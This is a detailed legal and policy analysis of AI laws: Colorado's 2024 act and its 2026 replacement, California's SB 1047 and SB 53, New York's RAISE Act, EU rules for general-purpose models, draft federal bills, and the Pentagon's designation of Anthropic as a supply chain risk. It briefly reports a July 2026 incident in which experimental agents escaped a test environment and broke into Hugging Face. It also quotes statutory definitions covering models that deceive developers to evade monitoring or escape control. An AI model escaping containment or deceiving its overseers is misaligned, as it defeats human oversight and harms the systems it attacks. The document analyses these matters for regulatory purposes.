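It was therefore unclear how to classify the employer's formula. It was not an AI system if a fixed formula infers nothing, but if the list shows that spreadsheets can be AI systems, the formula was high-risk because it rejected people. The spam filter probably performed a narrow procedural task, although a filter that discarded an emailed application had arguably denied someone a job opportunity.

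The fine-tuned model was clearly high-risk. The employer would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the system and give those it rejected the reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments only if they had not trained the system on their own data, so a small employer that fine-tuned the model on its hiring records would have lost the exemption.

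Any AI system became high-risk once someone deployed it for a consequential decision, so whether the frontier model was high-risk depended on how its customers used it. The developer's duty of care was narrower, covering only intended and contracted uses. The software industry group BSA (2024) proposed a similar limit for the definition, so that a system would be high-risk only if its purpose was to make consequential decisions. This would have made a developer's legal position much more predictable, but it would also have let a vendor avoid the act by describing a hiring tool as a general assistant.

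The act gave businesses some protections. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and a company that met its requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk framework. But the attorney general could choose additional frameworks and write rules on what the presumption required.

### Delay and replacement in Colorado

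Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company xAI challenged the act. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement, Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

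Polis signed a replacement on May 14, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills in the state senate, said the first "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of artificial intelligence. The new term covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for a decision about an individual. Without its exclusions, this definition would be broader than the 2024 one, because the technology need not infer anything. The exclusions narrow it effectively, unlike those in the 2024 law. The bill excludes spam filters entirely. It excludes spreadsheets only if they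 require human analysis and use no machine learning, so a formula that rejects applicants automatically may still be covered.

The output must also "materially influence" the decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Under the 2024 act, it was enough that the output could affect the outcome.

The replacement removes the employer's general duty of care and its obligations to run a risk programme and carry out yearly assessments. The employer must notify applicants that it uses the fine-tuned model and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain what part the model played. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The act does not cover the developer of a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends the product for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

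Colorado's legislators therefore reduced the duties more than the number of businesses subject to them. Morrison Foerster also describes the new law as broadly applicable. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Some consumer advocates also dislike broad definitions of AI, but for different reasons from industry. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) object that the label groups spam filters with hiring software, face recognition and companion chatbots. They think this helps companies resist regulation, because every bill starts to look like a vote on technological progress. They want legislators to name a technology, a setting or a harm instead. Colorado's new terms fit this advice, but the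 replacement act's lighter duties fall short of what Williams and Winters want. It does not require developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them.

### SB 1047 as introduced

California's Senate Bill 1047 dealt with much rarer and larger harms and did not cover spreadsheet formulas or spam filters. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). He was concerned about models that could help someone kill many people with a biological or chemical weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

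*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, argues that the bill set clear standards for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would cost more than $100 million to train and be substantially more powerful than existing models. On this view, only a few wealthy companies had reason to worry about the bill.

The February text was less clear. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance on benchmarks commonly used" to measure the best models. A model that fell short on one benchmark was still covered if its general capability was otherwise similar.

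The performance test addressed a real problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power. But it seems to have compared every later model with the performance that 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by two thirds each year, a model in 2027 would need only about 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match the 2024 standard. At constant prices, it would cost about $4 million instead of $100 million. The bill would therefore have applied to smaller companies each year. A developer would also have had to predict benchmark scores before training to find out whether the bill applied.

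Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after others modified it. If so, the developer made a "positive safety determination" and avoided most of the other duties. If not, it had to have strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down, and submit yearly certifications to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it, so few could honestly have made the determination for a model more capable than any before it.

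A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Some opponents exaggerated when they warned that developers could go to prison if somebody misused their model, because perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false. Their fear had some basis, though, because the certificate concerned a prediction about an untrained model, and after a disaster prosecutors could have searched the company's emails for signs that somebody had doubted the prediction.

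The bill defined any copy of a model, modified or not, as a derivative, and its main duties applied only to models that were not derivatives, so the employer in the example would have had none of those duties. The original developer had to prevent people from using either its own model or a derivative to cause critical harm. Companies that publish their weights objected most to this requirement, because they cannot supervise strangers who download a model and remove its safeguards. The rule also set no limit on retraining, so the original developer stayed responsible even for a copy that another company had spent heavily to retrain.

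In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model federal bill that, unlike SB 1047, would have required developers to get permission before training some systems. It sorted systems into tiers of concern, mainly by training compute, and would have required a federal permit for the upper tiers, starting at 10^26 operations. The spreadsheet formula and the spam filter would have been in the lowest tier, and the frontier model would have needed a permit. The fine-tuned copy would presumably have stayed in the same tier as the original model. Permits would have let officials examine a model before it did any harm, but with the same risk of delay as encryption licensing.

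### What the amendments changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between June 5 and August 22 alone. The most important differences between the first text and the one that the legislature passed in August are these:

| Subject | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
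| Fine-tuning | Every modified copy was a derivative | 3 × 10^25 operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take on the full duties | Take reasonable care against unreasonable risks |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury for a positive safety determination | Yearly statement signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
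| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Attorney general | "Shall" sue on reasonable cause | "May" sue |

Developers could now tell from their own accounts whether they were covered. The February text would have covered more models over time, but the cost floor reversed this. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and only a run of at least 2 × 10^26 operations reaches the floor. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds each year, but the $100 million floor would change only with inflation. Cheaper computing would therefore have exempted increasingly capable models, including any that turned out to be dangerous.

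The fine-tuning thresholds addressed the complaint that the bill would burden start-ups. An employer that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning still had no duties. But the text the California Legislature passed seems to contain a drafting mistake. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheap fine-tuning, which is how someone would most likely remove the safeguards from an open model. The original developer might still have been liable if its own model had materially enabled the harm.

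The safety standard changed in stages. The April text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". A later draft replaced the requirement to exclude the possibility of harm with one of "reasonable assurance". The August text required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had already cited the section of the state's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

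Supporters could therefore say that developers already had this duty. Critics could answer that courts know what a careful driver does but had never decided what a careful frontier developer does. The August text listed some considerations, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar companies. These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could follow its own protocol and still lose in court.

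In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed eliminating the limited duty exemption, which would have spared large models that were plainly harmless. Without it, the bill was easier to apply but treated every model above the threshold alike. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a broadly sympathetic essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the change made the bill more costly without improving safety. Pillsbury, a law firm, objected that the bill covered all large models regardless of their potential for harm.

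Two other broad provisions remained in the bill. The list of critical harms still ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity", which left developers to guess what else a court might include. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court struck down a similar open-ended clause, though in a criminal sentencing law. The bill also still required companies running large computing clusters to check the identity and purpose of customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. A cluster counted if it could perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

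### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that he was concerned about which models it covered. In his veto message he argued that the definition was too narrow, because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and too broad, because the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

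Wang and colleagues argue more generally that rules based on compute or model size are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because a model's harms depend on how people use it. They recommend regulating particular uses and their effects.

Regulating how AI is used works well for hiring, where the employer is easy to identify and has a reason to obey the law, but much less well for the harms in SB 1047. Someone planning a biological attack will ignore rules about use, so the state can do more by regulating the developer before anyone knows who the attacker will be. Newsom's criteria also resemble those Colorado had adopted four months earlier, which brought far more businesses under Colorado's act than SB 1047 would have covered. California returned to regulating frontier developers in 2025 with a narrower law, SB 53.

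### The four cases compared

| Law | Spreadsheet formula | Spam filter | Fine-tuned open model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, 2021 | Arguably high-risk | AI system, almost no duties | High-risk duties | No separate rules for general-purpose models |
| EU final text and guidelines | Outside | AI system, almost no duties | High-risk duties | General-purpose model rules |
| Colorado, 2024 | Unclear | Probably outside | Care, risk programme, assessments, notices, appeal | Depends on customers' uses |
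| Colorado, 2026 | Outside only if a person analyses the results | Outside | Notices, explanation, correction, human review | Outside if neither marketed nor permitted for such decisions |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Outside | Outside | Duties fall on the original developer | Safety determination or full duties |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Outside | Outside | No duties for the employer | Protocol, shutdown ability, audits, incident reports, reasonable care |

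A spreadsheet that screens job applicants was a problem only for the laws based on use. Wrongly rejecting an applicant does the same harm whether a formula or a neural network does it, so there is a case for covering both. Colorado's 2024 act was poorly drafted because employers couldn't tell whether it covered the spreadsheet. The EU's final text is clear on this point, but it lets an employer avoid the high-risk duties by using a cruder method.

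### Predictions about enforcement

SB 1047 never became law, and Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it took effect, so neither has an enforcement record. Any claim about whether officials would have enforced them selectively was a prediction.

The prediction was more plausible for Colorado. Its act would have applied to a large share of the state's employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, although some banks and insurers could comply by following other rules. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 to implement the act's 2026 replacement, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The office has other consumer protection staff, but with those resources it can investigate very few of the businesses involved.

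SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of developers and required them to publish their safety protocols with sensitive parts removed, so a company facing a lawsuit could have compared its precautions with its competitors'. Most defendants in selective enforcement cases can't get evidence nearly as good. The bill's weak point was its reasonable care standard, which would have let the attorney general sue one developer over precautions that were normal in the industry. For the $200 million model in the example, a first civil penalty could have reached $20 million and a later one $60 million, in addition to any damages. The original bill said the attorney general "shall" sue, which in theory would have removed the choice of targets, but officials would still have decided when they had reasonable cause.

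Colorado's replacement law should eventually produce some evidence of how it is enforced. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or the office thinks it cannot be fixed. In January 2028 and January 2029 the office must report how many lawsuits it filed and how many of these cure periods it offered, with separate figures for developers and for the businesses that use their products. It does not have to name the companies that it warned but did not sue.

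## Narrower frontier AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and left courts to decide what that meant. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. New York rewrote its frontier law in March 2026 to take a similar approach. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, cover more companies and give officials more discretion.

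### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and can be used for a wide range of tasks, so a very large weather model would probably not count. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

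Most of a company's obligations depend on the revenue test. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report dangerous incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for those that don't. An independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would count as smaller, though it would count as large if a big retailer owned it.

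The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a spending test instead. It applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had already agreed on changes with legislators, and that she signed them on March 27, 2026. Much of the new text, including the revenue test, came from California's law. New York kept an exemption for university research, which California's law lacks.

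The EU has two compute thresholds and no revenue test. Guidelines from the European Commission treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model and comply with copyright law. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and adds further duties, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as "the most advanced models", a standard that the law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes as deliberately broad because it is expected to evolve.

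| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Revenue test | Above $500 million for most duties | Above $500 million for most duties | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, keep technical documentation |
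| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general alone | Attorney general; a new state office for disclosure statements | European Commission alone |
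| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties on August 2, 2025; fines on August 2, 2026 |

The maximum penalties differ widely. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe the European Commission up to €300 million, but it could owe California at most $1 million per violation. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

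### Catastrophic risks and reportable incidents

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
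- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices. Unlike SB 1047's list of harms, it has no open-ended final category. Its threshold is also high, since a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count as a single incident.

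The AI Act sets no comparable number for systemic risk, which it defines by a model's reach and its possible effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer can tell whether it has passed 10^25 operations much more easily than it can tell which risks it must assess.

Both states' laws treat incidents separately from risks and define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The first two are a loss of control of a model and the theft of or tampering with a model's weights, but each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

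An attack in July 2026 shows how hard these words can be to apply. Experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one was reported hurt, so the two provisions about injury did not apply. A cyberattack without human oversight is on the list of catastrophic behaviours, but the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion threshold. The remaining provision, on deception, depends on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring and on what the test was for. A lawyer could reasonably argue that one of the year's most alarming AI incidents was not reportable.

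The EU's term, "serious incident", covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems in general, and it fits general-purpose models awkwardly. If an employer's hiring tool runs on someone else's model and discriminates, the model has arguably led indirectly to a breach of fundamental rights. A provider that reported every such case would overwhelm the Commission, but if it reported none, the Commission might disagree with its interpretation of the definition.

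### How fine-tuning counts

In California and New York, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold. If its developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Without this rule, a developer could stay outside the law by moving compute from the original run to a later stage of training.

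The wording is less clear when a company modifies someone else's model. Suppose the employer in the previous section spends $5,000 fine-tuning an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, fine-tuning uses 5 × 10^21 operations, one forty-thousandth of the original amount. If the original run counts towards the total, the employer's copy is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the employer has used hardly any. The better reading is that the employer has no duties under the law. Even if it did, it would face no civil penalty unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

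Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the employer's model, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $67 million. The company's duties would then cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the test applies only to downstream companies, so an original developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. The fraction is indicative, and the Commission can judge a smaller change significant.

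Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original training compute has an odd effect on small models. A third of 10^23 operations is about 3.3 × 10^22, which costs roughly $33,000 at the same price. A company that spent $40,000 modifying a small model could therefore become its provider, while one that spent $60 million modifying the employer's large model probably would not. None of these tests covers the cheap fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards.

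### How the thresholds age

The number of models above a fixed training compute threshold rises as companies build more computing capacity. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. The paper estimates the future supply of computing power for AI and divides the share used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. It projected about ten above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

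These are counts of models, and one company may train several a year, so the number of regulated companies should grow more slowly. The counts also rely on estimates because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Still, both forecasts suggest that many more companies will be regulated than the handful legislators had in mind.

Falling prices have a similar effect. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and that the price halves every two years. Suppose also, as in the discussion of SB 1047, that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by two thirds each year.

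| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to match today's 10^26 model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2 | $50 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million |
| 4 | $25 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | $310,000 |

The table's rates are assumptions, but it illustrates two problems. A company with $25 million could come under the law after four years, even though its model might be far behind the leaders. Another company could match today's frontier for about $310,000 while staying far below both the American and European thresholds. SB 1047's $100 million floor would have exempted the first company but would not have covered the second.

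Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, widens the gap. New York's original bill, as quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *RTFB the RAISE Act*, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if distilling it took more than $5 million of compute. The amended act has no such clause. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and may need another law.

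How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from a model's capabilities or from its lead over other models. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when newer models surpass it, but one that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have fixed the flaws it would find.

One alternative is to set the threshold relative to the compute used to train the largest model. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to about 15 models a year, and that this number would stay roughly stable, though with wide uncertainty. Such a rule would keep the covered group small, but developers would have to know how much compute their rivals had used, which is often secret. A model could also fall outside the rule simply because someone had trained a bigger one.

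SB 53 sets fixed thresholds but requires California's Department of Technology to review them every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, which is faster but gives the enforcer control over who is covered.

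### Terms that remain open

Critics of the first RAISE bill thought it was too vague. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", and raised the concern that it might cover small developers. In California, TechNet and other industry groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's amendments addressed much of the complaint about coverage. A company can now tell from its training records and accounts whether it is a large frontier developer, but it is harder to tell what counts as a violation.

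Both state laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. This provision is the most open to misuse, because it regulates speech and is not limited to the documents the laws require. An executive who says in an interview that a model is safe, or that it could destroy civilisation, has made a statement about catastrophic risk, and experts disagree widely about both claims. The laws protect statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a sincere statement that a court finds unreasonable is not protected. Courts might limit the clause to facts, such as test results, and exclude predictions. Until they do, an attorney general can choose from many interviews, posts and speeches when looking for a violation.

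The duty to follow one's own framework is clearer, since a company can hardly claim it lacked fair notice of a rule it wrote. But precise promises are easier to break than general ones, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. New York's law may reduce this problem a little by requiring the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include.

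New York also gives its regulator more power. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the new office decides what information the statement must contain. The act gives the office no express power to reject a statement, so the filing requirement is not a licence like the one encryption exporters needed. But the office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements if it decides they will "facilitate safety and transparency", a phrase that could cover almost any such requirement.

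The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which Maria Vullo led when she allegedly offered Lloyd's leniency in return for dropping gun groups. That allegation concerned a different official and a much larger industry, but it is still a good reason for the office to set out its optional demands in published rules that apply to every developer.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI had published a framework promising to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control,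 and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. It then released three models, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

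The accusation about the missing tiers looks fairly strong. SB 53 requires each report on a new model to summarise the risk assessments the developer conducted under its framework, and OpenAI itself chose to include loss of control as a category. OpenAI's best answer may be that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, or that its other tests amounted to the same assessment. A court would have to interpret the framework's wording closely, but it would not have to decide what a reasonable developer does.

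The penalty is harder to predict because SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If three releases each lack four tiers, the maximum could be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in November, and the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

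A watchdog's accusations, without any penalty cases, are not enough to show whether officials enforce SB 53 selectively. If Bonta brought a case over the missing tiers, OpenAI would be in a much better position than the defendants in *Armstrong*, because it could check its competitors' frameworks and model reports for promises that they had broken too. It could not check their incident reports, which both states keep confidential. The states' annual summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so nobody outside government will be able to tell whether officials ignored one company's late report and punished another's.

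### Objections that the laws are now too narrow

Safety advocates have the opposite complaint from Clark's. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the frameworks, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Both states require developers to describe how they set danger thresholds and reduce risks, but neither sets a minimum standard for the result. SB 1047 would have required independent audits, whereas the two state laws only require developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, a much weaker requirement.

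Developers also face no penalty under these laws for causing a catastrophe if they published honest documents, kept their promises and reported on time. Other laws may still make them liable, because both acts leave existing duties in place. But a prosecutor or injured person would then rely on older, broader rules whose requirements are less certain.

The narrow drafting gives companies clear notice and limits what officials can use against them, but it does so partly by requiring rather little of them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. A company that found a promised test expensive or embarrassing could rationally skip it and pay the penalty, though the publicity might deter it more than the fine.

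### The federal drafts

Congress has considered replacing at least some of these state laws. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly regulate developers, so they would probably be affected. Laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's, might survive.

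In return, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year, which neither state requires. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as those developers. House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates still opposed the draft. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

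Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. It would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors want uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

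A single national law would save developers from having to satisfy several regulators with slightly different deadlines. It would also change the risk of selective enforcement. A company that has annoyed one attorney general may face a case that others would not bring when there are several enforcers. If only the federal government could enforce the law, an administration could choose not to enforce it against its friends, and no state could step in.

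SB 53 and the RAISE Act each let their state accept a federal incident reporting system that is at least as strict as the state's own. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, but no federal law does so yet. As of early December 2026, neither house appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act. If it does not pass before the new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

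## The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic, 2026

Officials who dislike an AI developer can do much more damage to it with older procurement laws than with the frontier AI laws. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation under US procurement statutes that lets officials exclude a supplier's products from government systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. The department relied on two statutes with different definitions, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

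### The contract and its two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

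Both restrictions were only terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

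On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile,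 since the first treats Claude as too dangerous for the military to use, while the second assumes the military needs it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. In his post, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also barred all the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized it.

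Michael's four-page risk memo was dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of their contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

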